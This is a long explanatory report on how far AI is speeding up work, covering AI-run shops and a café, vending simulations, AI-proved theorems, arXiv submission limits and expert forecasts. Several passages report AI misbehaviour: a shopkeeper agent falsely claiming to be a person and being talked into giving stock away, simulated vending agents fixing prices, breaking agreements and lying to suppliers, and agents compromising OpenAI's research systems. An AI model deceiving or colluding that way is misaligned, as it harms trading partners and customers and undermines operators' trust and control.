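In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) measured how AI advice affected the revenue and profit that business owners reported. They recruited 640 Kenyans who ran small businesses such as restaurants, poultry farms and internet cafés. Half could ask a GPT-4 assistant for advice over WhatsApp, and the other half received business training guides, which hardly anyone used.

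On average, the assistant had no detectable effect. But the average concealed a split, which the researchers had planned in advance to look for. Owners whose businesses had started below the median did nearly 10% worse because of the assistant, according to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, while those above it may have done over 15% better. (The 2024 draft put the loss at 8%.)

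Both groups asked similar questions and received similar advice, averaging about two dozen suggestions per owner, but they followed different suggestions. The weaker owners were especially likely to cut prices and buy advertising. If a shop buys bread for 80 cents and sells it for a dollar, cutting the price by 10% halves its margin, so it has to sell twice as many loaves to earn the same profit. The stronger owners found changes that suited their business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

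In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, by contrast, AI helped the least creative writers most. A writer can get a decent story by accepting a decent plot, but a business owner has to know which of several sensible-sounding suggestions will work in their location. "You need expertise as a complement to AI access," David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School. He estimated that the assistant cost a few dollars per participant, a tiny fraction of the cost of the Indian consulting.

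Price is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to getting advice. But the Indian consultants stayed for months and helped plants carry out their recommendations, which a chatbot on a phone could not do. That might explain part of the difference in results. The businesses themselves might also explain part of it, since the median Kenyan owner was 26 and had been trading for a year, and some earned only $15 a month. A later model might give less generic advice, or prompt owners for their margins before recommending a price cut.

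AI can do better when a manager gives it one well-defined step. In a 2025 study, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice interviewer or a choice between them. Human recruiters made every hiring decision. AI interviews led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after 30 days, and 78% of applicants given a choice picked the AI. The experiment shows that managers can automate part of hiring without giving up the decision.

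### An AI shopkeeper

In other tests, an AI runs a whole business. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop that the company set up in its San Francisco office with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI agents. For about a month, the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs restocked the shop's fridge.

The model was good at finding suppliers, including two for a Dutch chocolate milk, but bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount although they were nearly all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, it said it would stop offering discount codes, but resumed within days. For a while,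 it also claimed to be a person wearing a blue blazer.

The shop did much better in a second phase, and weeks with losses largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) attributes a good part of this to changes in the procedures and information given to the model. The AI shopkeeper now had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them, and could always see what it had paid for an item. Anthropic concluded that "bureaucracy matters", because procedures give a business a kind of institutional memory.

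Anthropic also appointed a second AI agent as chief executive, with sales targets and power over the shopkeeper's finances, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same underlying model, so they shared many weaknesses. A third agent, which handled custom clothing, was more useful because it had a separate job.

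| Problem | What happened next | Better model or better organisation? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Rare once the shopkeeper saw its costs and checked prices first | Mostly organisation |
| Unwise discounts | Fell with firmer instructions, a chief executive and customers who tired of asking | Mostly organisation |
| Agents chatting all night about "eternal transcendence" | Stopped after firmer instructions | Organisation |
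| Agreeing to an illegal contract for onions | A member of staff noticed | Neither |
| Announcing a member of staff as chief executive after a faulty vote | People took back control | Neither |

The last column is a judgement, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period. A clean test would have run both the old and new models with each set of tools and instructions. Without that test, nobody can say exactly how much of the improvement came from the newer models, Sonnet 4.0 and 4.5.

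Customers who tried to cheat the AI remained a problem. Anthropic let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* try a version in their newsroom, and they persuaded it to give its stock away. Futurism reports that it started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

### A store and a café

In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to businesses open to the public. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) describes Andon Market in San Francisco, where an agent called Luna chooses the goods and sets the prices. The store stocked Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that a journalist who visited in September found no customers and that the store was losing money fast.

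In April, a café opened in Stockholm with a budget of $21,000 and an AI agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that by mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of food and drink and spent over $16,000. Some of the spending was for opening the café, but some went on 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins. Mona also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. When the staff objected, Mona suggested using a high-speed oven, in which the eggs would probably have exploded. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) collects such episodes.

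Andon Labs blamed the repeated orders on the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. When an old order dropped out of the window, Mona had no record of it. A longer memory might fix this, but so would a stock list like the one that helped the office shop.

The café was still losing money in November. On most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the takings, according to Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. Many cafés with human managers also lose money in their first year. Andon Labs did not run a similar café with a human manager for comparison, so nobody knows how much of the loss is due to Mona.

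The San Francisco store also raised the question of who is responsible for results. Luna told Sherwood News that the store's success or failure "is on me". In August the store fired a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Luna issued warnings and recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026).

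Nobody can sue software, so if the dismissal had been unlawful, the worker would have had to make a claim against the people or the company behind Luna. Luna itself had no wages or savings to lose. The risk of a claim gives those people a reason to keep reviewing such decisions even if Luna gets much better at them.

### Vending machines in a simulation

Experiments in real shops are slow and hard to compare, so Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation. *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's page tracking results on this test, describes the task as running a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model handles stock, prices, late deliveries, refund demands and suppliers who try to cheat it. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, but no person has played through the year to earn that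 amount.

Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000. That summer, Andon Labs had three newer models compete on one simulated street, and Claude Opus 5 finished first with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The two figures aren't strictly comparable because Opus 5 had to share its customers with rivals. Both are well under a fifth of the human estimate.

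How the models competed is more revealing than their scores. They bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it dropped its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report that Reece (2026) quotes. This undercut the others and reduced its 65-cent margin by one cent. Opus 5 went further. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it broke 11 agreements and lied to suppliers.

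The AI that ran the office shop in 2025 lost money by being too obliging. More capable models had fixed that fault, at least in the simulation, but the 2026 winner made money by deceiving its partners. Price fixing is illegal in most countries, and real suppliers stop dealing with customers who lie to them. A one-year simulation is too short and too simple for the winner to face many of these consequences.

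### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI also graded six recent models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standard it expects of its employees. It published the results in November 2026 as *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of the models met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

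On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference matters for management because a manager who can't recognise better work will approve the wrong version. Models more than two years older had a similar result at Procter & Gamble, where they improved the ideas but not the choice among them.

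The test has limits. One small research group set the tasks and the standard, and an average of 82% might be enough for an employer who expects less or has someone available to finish the work. The tasks also involved little coordination or persuasion.

### Whether the next model will fix it

The shop experiments give some support to the view that AI will take over management. In spring 2025 the models could not keep a fridge profitable, but by the end of that year they were mostly covering their costs. Many of the remaining failures, such as forgotten orders, look like memory problems that engineers know how to work on, and human managers also hire the wrong people and fall for bad deals. Even after the first, loss-making month, Anthropic thought AI middle managers were plausible, because they only have to match human performance at a lower cost in some cases.

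The opposite reading is that the hard part of management is dealing with trust, authority and conflicting interests, and that a more capable model does not remove these problems. An AI shopkeeper that is harder to fool helps the shop only until customers use equally good models to haggle. The Indian mill owners had people capable of running their plants but lacked people they trusted with the money.

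Trust also takes time to earn. Suppose a board wants to see three years of results before it lets an AI set budgets. A faster model wouldn't shorten the wait, and if its maker replaces it every few months, no single model would complete the trial. The board might instead trust the maker, as airlines do when they buy a new aircraft design, or ask for a guarantee against losses. The delay would then depend on how long insurers and lawyers take to learn how often such systems fail.

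The delays that More described would also shrink if both sides of a deal let machines negotiate for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small example, in which Claude agents haggled with one another on behalf of the company's staff. Little was at stake in these deals, and in one of them an agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The staff did not have to be present, but they had agreed beforehand to let agents deal for them.

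Each reading therefore seems right about part of the job. Analysis and routine coordination have improved with better models and tools, and will probably continue to. Persuasion is less clear, because the AI shopkeepers have mostly been the ones persuaded. Responsibility for results has hardly changed, since a person or a company still bears the loss when something goes wrong. How quickly the whole job accelerates depends on how many decisions people will delegate while remaining responsible for them.

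### From a shop to a corporation

Evidence from small businesses may not carry over to large ones. Luna's store had a handful of staff and no rival departments. The simulated vending business has suppliers who lie, but no colleague who wants a plan to fail. If a company of 50,000 people plans to merge two divisions, one of the two directors could lose their job. That director may also control the figures used to analyse the merger, so an AI could finish the analysis in a minute and still have the wrong figures.

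The experiment at Procter & Gamble, a large company, took employees out of the company hierarchy for a day and gave them a partner and a clear task, so it could not measure how long a proposal waits for a budget. The Indian trial followed organisational change for years, but it took place in family firms where the owner could order a new routine without asking a board.

A proper test of AI in large organisations would randomly assign it to some companies or divisions, leave others without it, and follow both for several years. Few chief executives would let a researcher choose which divisions get the technology. Even if they did, employees in the other divisions could use AI on their own phones. The models would also change several times before the results came in, and the J-curve could hide any early gains.

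## Observed effects where AI output has grown fast

Nobody has run that trial, but AI has already multiplied output in a few fields, where researchers can see what happened to the extra work. The four measures of acceleration (volume, cost per work, pace of stylistic change and judged quality) have changed by very different amounts across fields.

### Music with few listeners

Since early 2025, the streaming company Deezer has used software to detect songs made entirely by AI. At first it received about 10,000 of them a day, according to The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer* (2026). In July 2026, Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) announced that these songs had outnumbered all other new tracks for the first time. By October, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content*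 (2026).

Music In Africa's *AI-generated music surges on Deezer as synthetic uploads spike sharply* reports that AI songs made up 39% of new tracks in January 2026, at 60,000 a day, and 44% in April, at 75,000 a day. Those shares imply that Deezer also received about 95,000 other tracks a day in both months, so the AI songs added to other uploads rather than replacing them.

AI songs account for only 1% to 3% of streams on Deezer. AI can increase the number of songs but not the time people have to listen to them. If each song lasts three minutes, hearing a single day's supply of AI songs would take more than six months of nonstop listening.

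Many of the streams don't involve a listener either. Deezer found that up to 85% of streams of AI songs in 2025 were fraudulent. If that rate held in 2026, genuine plays of AI songs would make up less than half a percent of all streams.

US prosecutors described how streaming fraud works when they charged the musician Michael Smith in 2024. Smith estimated that 1,040 fake accounts could each play about 636 songs a day. That makes 661,440 plays, worth about $3,300 a day at half a cent each. So many plays of one song would attract attention, so Smith needed a huge catalogue to spread them over. AI supplied the songs, whose quality hardly matters in this kind of fraud.

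The low share of streams doesn't prove that listeners dislike AI songs. Deezer keeps the AI songs it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so most users never hear them, and in blind tests most people can't tell them from human songs. New human songs also compete with decades of older music, and Deezer doesn't report their share of streams for comparison. The true share for AI songs could be higher, since Michigan Public (2025) reports that Deezer's detector recognises only the output of certain tools. Deezer also sells the detector to other companies, which gives it an interest in reporting large numbers of AI songs.

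Some AI music has found an audience. The Velvet Sundown, an AI band, passed a million monthly listeners on Spotify in the summer of 2025, before its makers admitted using AI. That November the AI act Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads, although so few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales were enough. The AI singer Xania Monet reached one of Billboard's radio charts with lyrics by Telisha Jones, a poet from Mississippi. Jones uses AI much as a songwriter uses an instrument, and has less in common with the people who upload songs for bots to play.

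In 2025 Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told Michigan Public that his team had wondered whether AI songs were a new musical scene or whether young people would switch to them, but had seen neither. He described much of the music as essentially spam. This is weak evidence about AI's effect on musical style, because the tools were very new.

### Theorems that had waited for decades

Proving a theorem is also creative work, because someone has to think of the argument and often has to invent a mathematical object. Unlike a song, though, a proof is either right or wrong.

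Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, reported in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that an internal OpenAI model solved ten more significant open problems in August 2026. One concerned a type of quantum game that Henry Yuen had spent a couple of years working on as a graduate student. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) wrote that this batch affected him in a way that earlier AI results had not, because specialists cared deeply about the answers.

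OpenAI then released 722 manuscripts in October. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge got Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, on the same day, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). AI was solving problems so quickly that Aaronson stopped writing about each one, but he made an exception for a conjecture named after him (*Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, 2026).

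In mathematics, the work was judged more important as its volume grew, which did not happen in music. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that the work could also be original.

The conjecture concerns a puzzle in which each of many points must get one of a fixed number of colours. Each rule links two points, and the colour of one determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find, because anyone can colour one point and follow the rules from there. But if the best colouring breaks even 1% of the rules, this method can fail. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is extremely hard to tell a puzzle in which some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one in which no colouring obeys more than 1%. If so, it is also extremely hard to do even slightly better than the standard approximate methods for many practical optimisation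 problems.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), her husband's account of the release, reports that she called the construction in OpenAI's proof completely new. She also complained that the paper read like the work of "someone who's on psychedelics" and named earlier results without explaining their use.

Another result, on multiplying large tables of numbers, contradicted what many experts believed. When two tables double in width and height, the usual method takes eight times as many steps. In the late 1960s Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven times as many. Many computer scientists were extremely confident that the best possible factor was four, which corresponds to an exponent of 2. OpenAI proved in November that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which makes the factor about 4.8. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY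 SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) writes that he had not expected proving any exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP.

### What mathematicians still have to do

People still choose most of the questions. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "New Math from OpenAI" (October 2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model solved or made progress on 372. The most famous had been open for decades, so the results of 2026 partly reflect a backlog built up since 1859. As models clear that backlog, the ability to pose good new questions will matter more, and nobody has yet shown how well AI does that.

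People also have to check what a machine has proved. The Xena Project's "...and the proof is checked in Lean" (November 2026) reports that about 45% of OpenAI's papers came with code that a computer can check. The Lean program confirms that each step of a formal proof follows from the previous ones, but it can't confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind. In Lean, for example, 2 − 3 equals 0 for non-negative whole numbers, and dividing by zero gives 0, so a careless translation can turn a deep conjecture into something false or trivial. Papers without such code need referees. OpenAI withdrew three of its manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch.

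Understanding the proofs is the slowest step. When the October papers came out, Aaronson wrote that people had understood almost none of them. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof of the hypothesis comes with 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Reading one line a second for eight hours a day, a person would need more than 600 working days to finish it. Mathematicians will instead look for a short explanation, possibly with AI's help.

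This slows mathematics only if a person must understand each result before the next can be proved. OpenAI's two results on multiplying tables suggest that this may not be necessary. The company proved the upper limit in October and the matching lower limit seven weeks later, long before mathematicians could have absorbed the whole October release.

Competition from AI has also led some researchers to publish sooner. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes three computer scientists who rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof. Their rush is not evidence that they could think any faster.

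### Two papers a month

Most papers that researchers write with AI are far less important. Many of them go to arXiv, the largest server for preprints (papers that have not yet gone through a journal's review). *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took almost eight years to double the first time and about two years the second time.

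Volunteer moderators screen arXiv's papers, and the number of moderators did not double. The September submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a small proportion of authors took up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, and that good papers could wait days or weeks as a result (Gault, 2026). arXiv had already restricted review articles, asked new authors for an endorsement and threatened one-year bans. On 1 October 2026 it limited everyone to two submissions a month.

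Boboris calls the limit a stopgap. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. The limit did not immediately reduce submissions. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education, but one month is too short to judge the policy.

The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that the moderators' capacity now determines how much science enters the record each month. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory might get from a question to a result in days, and would soon reach the limit of two submissions a month. More predicted this kind of institutional brake in 1998, but it is easy to get round. At that rate, one person would need 30 years to submit OpenAI's 722 manuscripts to arXiv. OpenAI put them on GitHub, a code-sharing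 site, where no moderator had to approve them.

Researchers can post papers outside the server, but they can't as easily replace the screening that moderators do for readers. A mathematician has some reason to open a paper from OpenAI, but a student from a little-known university who posts a proof on a personal website may get no readers, especially when thousands of others do the same.

### Inside OpenAI

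Feedback matters most in AI research, where better research tools lead directly to better AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that the company's AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by its research staff. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. By October that figure was $2,400.

OpenAI published a follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, in November. Its main estimates, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), cover tasks that agents completed without human help.

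| Type of task | Earlier success | Latest success |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% (March) | 46% (October) |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% (March) | 35% (October) |
| Monitoring training runs for problems | – | 79% (August–October) |
| Writing code that runs models for users | – | 25% (August–October) |

If researchers delegate whatever agents do well, they spend more of their own time on the rest. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottlenecks and that computing power will be a further limit. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of what its agents wrote in the first eight months of 2026. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

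Research therefore speeds up less than the volume of code does. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside assessment from early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, compared with 1.4 times at the start of the year. Clark's figure for the increase in code at Anthropic was almost ten times. The two figures don't cover the same months, but the gap is too large to explain easily by timing alone.

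OpenAI's September report also contains a real example of Kurzweil's stones in a stream, the obstacles that progress flows around. After agents compromised its research systems in July, the company restricted training. In August it found signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on the model into more secure environments. The following week, the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59%. Researchers shifted computing power to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. Total computing use hardly changed, although the replacement experiments may have been less valuable than the ones they replaced.

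Agents have also changed how OpenAI's researchers deal with one another. Several teams held office hours where colleagues could get help with experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers presumably get answers faster from an agent, but they have fewer occasions to hear what other teams are working on.

### The end of decomp.dev

A community of video game hobbyists went through a more drastic version of this. They took games apart and wrote new source code for them, so that others could study the games or adapt them to new machines. A project could take a team of volunteers years. In the strictest form of the hobby, volunteers compile their code and compare the result with the original game byte by byte, so they always know how much work remains.

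TechSpot's "Decompilation on Steroids" (October 2026) explains that this automatic comparison makes the work well suited to AI agents. By autumn the agents had taken over much of it. 404 Media reported that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers followed the progress of such projects, announced on 15 October that it was closing and said AI had broken the community side of the work.

The hobby of rebuilding games had accelerated enormously, measured by volume and time per work. But many volunteers had joined to solve puzzles with other people, and a machine that solves every puzzle overnight takes away that reason to meet. Customers of a business, by contrast, mostly want the product. The volunteers could go on rebuilding games by hand, as people still knit jumpers, but they would know that the result already existed or soon could.

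### Human play after superhuman programs

Go and chess players have had superhuman programs for much longer, and people still play both games. In a 2023 paper, "Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty", Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and colleagues used a strong program to judge 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. The quality of play had been fairly stable for decades, then rose after AlphaGo's victory in 2016. Players also tried moves that nobody had played in the same position before, and these new moves became better on average.

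One weakness is that a player who memorises a program's favoured moves will score well when a similar program evaluates them. The improvement would still be real, since those moves do win games, but part of the new creativity may come from the program. Beheim's finding of only modest disruption does not contradict the paper, since it covers just the first two moves.

Chess offers better evidence of cause and effect, because players in the West got chess computers earlier than those in the Soviet bloc. Fabian Gaessler and Henning Piezunka used this difference in "Training with AI" (2023). They found that the computers helped players improve by standing in for human training partners. The computers were an imperfect substitute, because players who trained with them did not learn to exploit typically human mistakes.

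In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the program AlphaZero and taught them to four chess grandmasters through example positions. All four then solved more positions of the same kind than before. The study was small and had no control group, but it shows that experts can sometimes learn an idea that a machine discovered, even without a verbal explanation from the machine.

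Programs have also made parts of chess more predictable. Leading players prepare openings at home with a computer, and whoever remembers more of the analysis has an advantage. All 12 regular games in the 2018 world championship match were drawn. Partly in response, some of the best players have taken up a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces into one of 960 arrangements, too many for anyone to memorise openings for them all. The variant was more than two decades old when Magnus Carlsen and others began to promote it heavily. Faster machines helped to prompt this change, but people made it by reorganising the game so that their own thinking would matter again.

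### Whether cheap checking explains the pattern

The fields differ most in what became scarce once output was plentiful.

| Field | What grew | What is scarce now |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | Volume | Listeners' time |
| Mathematics | Volume and importance of results | Understanding, and perhaps good questions |
| Preprints | Volume | Moderators' and readers' time |
| AI research at OpenAI | Code and experiments | Judgement and computing power |
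| Rebuilding games | Speed | A reason for volunteers to take part |
| Go | Quality of play | Players' time to study |

A popular explanation for these differences is that AI advances first where tasks are verifiable. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in one attempt out of a hundred. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.99^n

With 500 attempts this is 99.3%. If software can pick out a correct attempt, the model is almost certain to solve the problem. If nobody can tell which attempts are correct and someone picks one at random, the chance is still 1%. The check also has to be reliable. A check that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred would let through about five wrong answers along with the five right ones. (In practice, attempts by one model often fail in the same way, so extra attempts help less than the formula suggests.)

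Companies can use the same checks in training, by rewarding a model each time its answer passes. This may help explain the fast progress in mathematics, in rebuilding games, and in Go, where a program can play millions of games against itself, each with a clear winner. It may also help explain why AI shopkeepers have improved slowly. Profit is easy to measure, but a café takes months to make or lose money, so a model gets few chances to learn from the result.

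How easily AI output can be checked seems to explain where AI reaches the highest quality better than it explains where volume grows. AI could write passable poems and paint convincing pictures years before it could prove an important theorem, although no software can confirm that a poem is good. Companies used people's ratings as a rough check, which was enough for pleasant, competent work. AI songs multiplied because they cost almost nothing to make and nobody had to check them.

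OpenAI's success rates also don't fit neatly with the idea that AI does best at work software can check. Agents succeeded at writing code for running a model only 25% of the time, even though software can test whether such code works. They did much better at watching training runs, which sounds more like a matter of judgement. One possible explanation is that testing the code realistically is possible but requires many expensive chips and real traffic.

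Proof checking also doesn't explain the order in which AI advanced through the parts of mathematics, since Lean can in principle check any of them. Early in 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that models were better where they could write code to search for a counterexample, and "just not that good" at algebraic geometry and number theory. The Riemann hypothesis, a number theory problem, was settled before the end of the year. Litt may still have been right about which areas came first, because a program that can test ideas along the way gets more guidance than one that gets feedback only on the finished proof.

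Work in verifiable fields such as mathematics and software also consists of text or code, needs no laboratory or customers, and interests the people who build AI. AI's progress there therefore isn't enough to separate the effect of checking from that of these other traits. A useful test would be a field where work is easy to check reliably but AI companies have little interest, or one that they care about a great deal but can't check.

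### Causes and slow effects

None of these fields has a control group. Submissions to arXiv were rising before chatbots existed. If they had kept growing at the average rate of 2016 to 2024, the server would have received about 24,700 in September 2026. It received nearly 16,000 more, which is a rough estimate of the extra papers due to AI. This estimate is too high if the number of researchers had started to grow faster for other reasons, and too low if AI had already increased submissions in 2024.

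Success rates have a different problem because they depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Suppose agents succeed at 80% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers delegate 50 of each, the overall rate is 45%. If they learn from experience and delegate only 20 of the hard ones, the rate rises to 60%, although the agents are no better. If they become more ambitious and delegate more hard tasks, the rate falls. OpenAI cautions that its estimates do not isolate changes in capability. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a research group that tests models from outside the companies, conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

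Effects that take more than a few years to appear cannot be observed yet. Students who began their doctorates in autumn 2026, for example, will not finish for several years. Yuen counts his work on quantum games among his proudest, and it helped make him an expert. If AI solves the problems graduate students used to learn from, mathematics may have fewer people in 2040 who can understand a new proof or ask a good question. Students might equally learn faster with an AI tutor that is always available and start on harder problems sooner, as young Go players have.

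## Forecasts and expert positions on what will limit the acceleration

We can't yet observe the mathematicians of 2040, so for slow effects like these we have to rely on what informed people expect. We should weigh their expectations by how accurate their past forecasts were, and some of those forecasts can now be checked.

### What AI researchers expected in 2023

In October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published in leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Respondents estimated when various tasks would become feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to.

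| Task | When researchers gave it even odds | State of things in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A song that experienced listeners can't tell from a new one by a particular artist | By 2028 | Probably feasible |
| A song good enough for the US Top 40 | By 2033 at the latest | Close, and perhaps done |
| A story or novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list | About 2030 | No confirmed case seems to exist |
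| Solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics | About 2050 | Done |

The most likely AI-generated hit is "Rubberz" by the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that an executive at the company Treblo had apparently confirmed that AI generated the song, which would make it the first such song on Billboard's Hot 100. A song on the Hot 100 is not necessarily in the Top 40. Stereogum called the song "genuinely terrible", and its success is weak evidence of quality because Flexin already had an audience as a member of the group Shoreline Mafia.

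Another AI song, "Through My Soul", credited to a fictitious singer called Enlly Blue, passed 11 million views on YouTube. The composer Adrian Younge thought it sounded "constructed rather than performed", so he recorded a live version with his band and added it to their touring set, according to ArtistDirect's *Human Musicians Reclaim AI-Generated Hit "Through My Soul"* (2026).

The bestseller forecast is harder to check. Readers rate writing lower when they know AI produced it, so an author who had used AI for a whole novel would have a reason to hide it. The forecast has also varied widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on the first survey in the series, gave 2049. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) gives 2059 for that survey and 2034 for a similar one in 2019. The date was about 2038 in 2022, according to The Decoder, and about 2030 a year later, according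 to AI Impacts, which runs the main series.

Part of this movement comes from the analysis. Each respondent gives only three answers, each pairing a year with a probability, so analysts have to decide what curve to fit to each person's answers and how to combine the curves (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

The researchers were furthest off in mathematics, which is much closer to their own field than pop music is. They gave even odds that AI would solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list by about 2050. An OpenAI model solved long-standing problems in October 2026, and the Riemann hypothesis, which is on that list, followed in November. Some of the researchers also named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. Judging by events so far, they had the order nearly backwards, since they named computing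 and mathematics 91 times, more often than management (49) and the arts, entertainment, sport and media (39) combined.

### Every task and every occupation

Grace and her coauthors also asked when machines would surpass people at everything, and they used two wordings. One group estimated when unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when machines could do the same for every *occupation*. These are the years by which each group gave even odds, with the 2016 figures from the journal version by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) and the companion report on that survey:

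| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Both versions of the question told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore work such as jury service where being human is an advantage in itself, so the gap of 69 years in 2023 is not an estimate of how long society would lag behind technology. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job almost immediately.

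A former employee of AI Impacts discusses the possible explanations in *High-Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*. One is that respondents ignored the instruction and thought about adoption when they read the word "labor". If so, they expected people to keep jobs for more than half a century after machines could do them better and more cheaply, which would be close to the narrow claim. But the survey can't show that they meant this.

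The examples may also have influenced the answers. Many respondents had considered tasks such as folding laundry or playing a new video game before they were asked about every task. Before the question about every occupation, they had considered surgeons and AI researchers, then thought of a job especially hard to automate. Having just thought about surgery probably leads people to give a later date.

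The author's best guess is that people understood "task" too narrowly. A theatre director's tasks include drawing up a rehearsal schedule and lighting a scene, but the job also includes vaguer responsibilities that few people would list as tasks, such as noticing that the cast has lost faith in the play. If that guess is right, the researchers may have sensed a real difference between well-defined work and the rest of a job, but the figure of 69 years does not measure that difference.

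Even the way respondents were asked to express a date had a large effect. Those who gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away.

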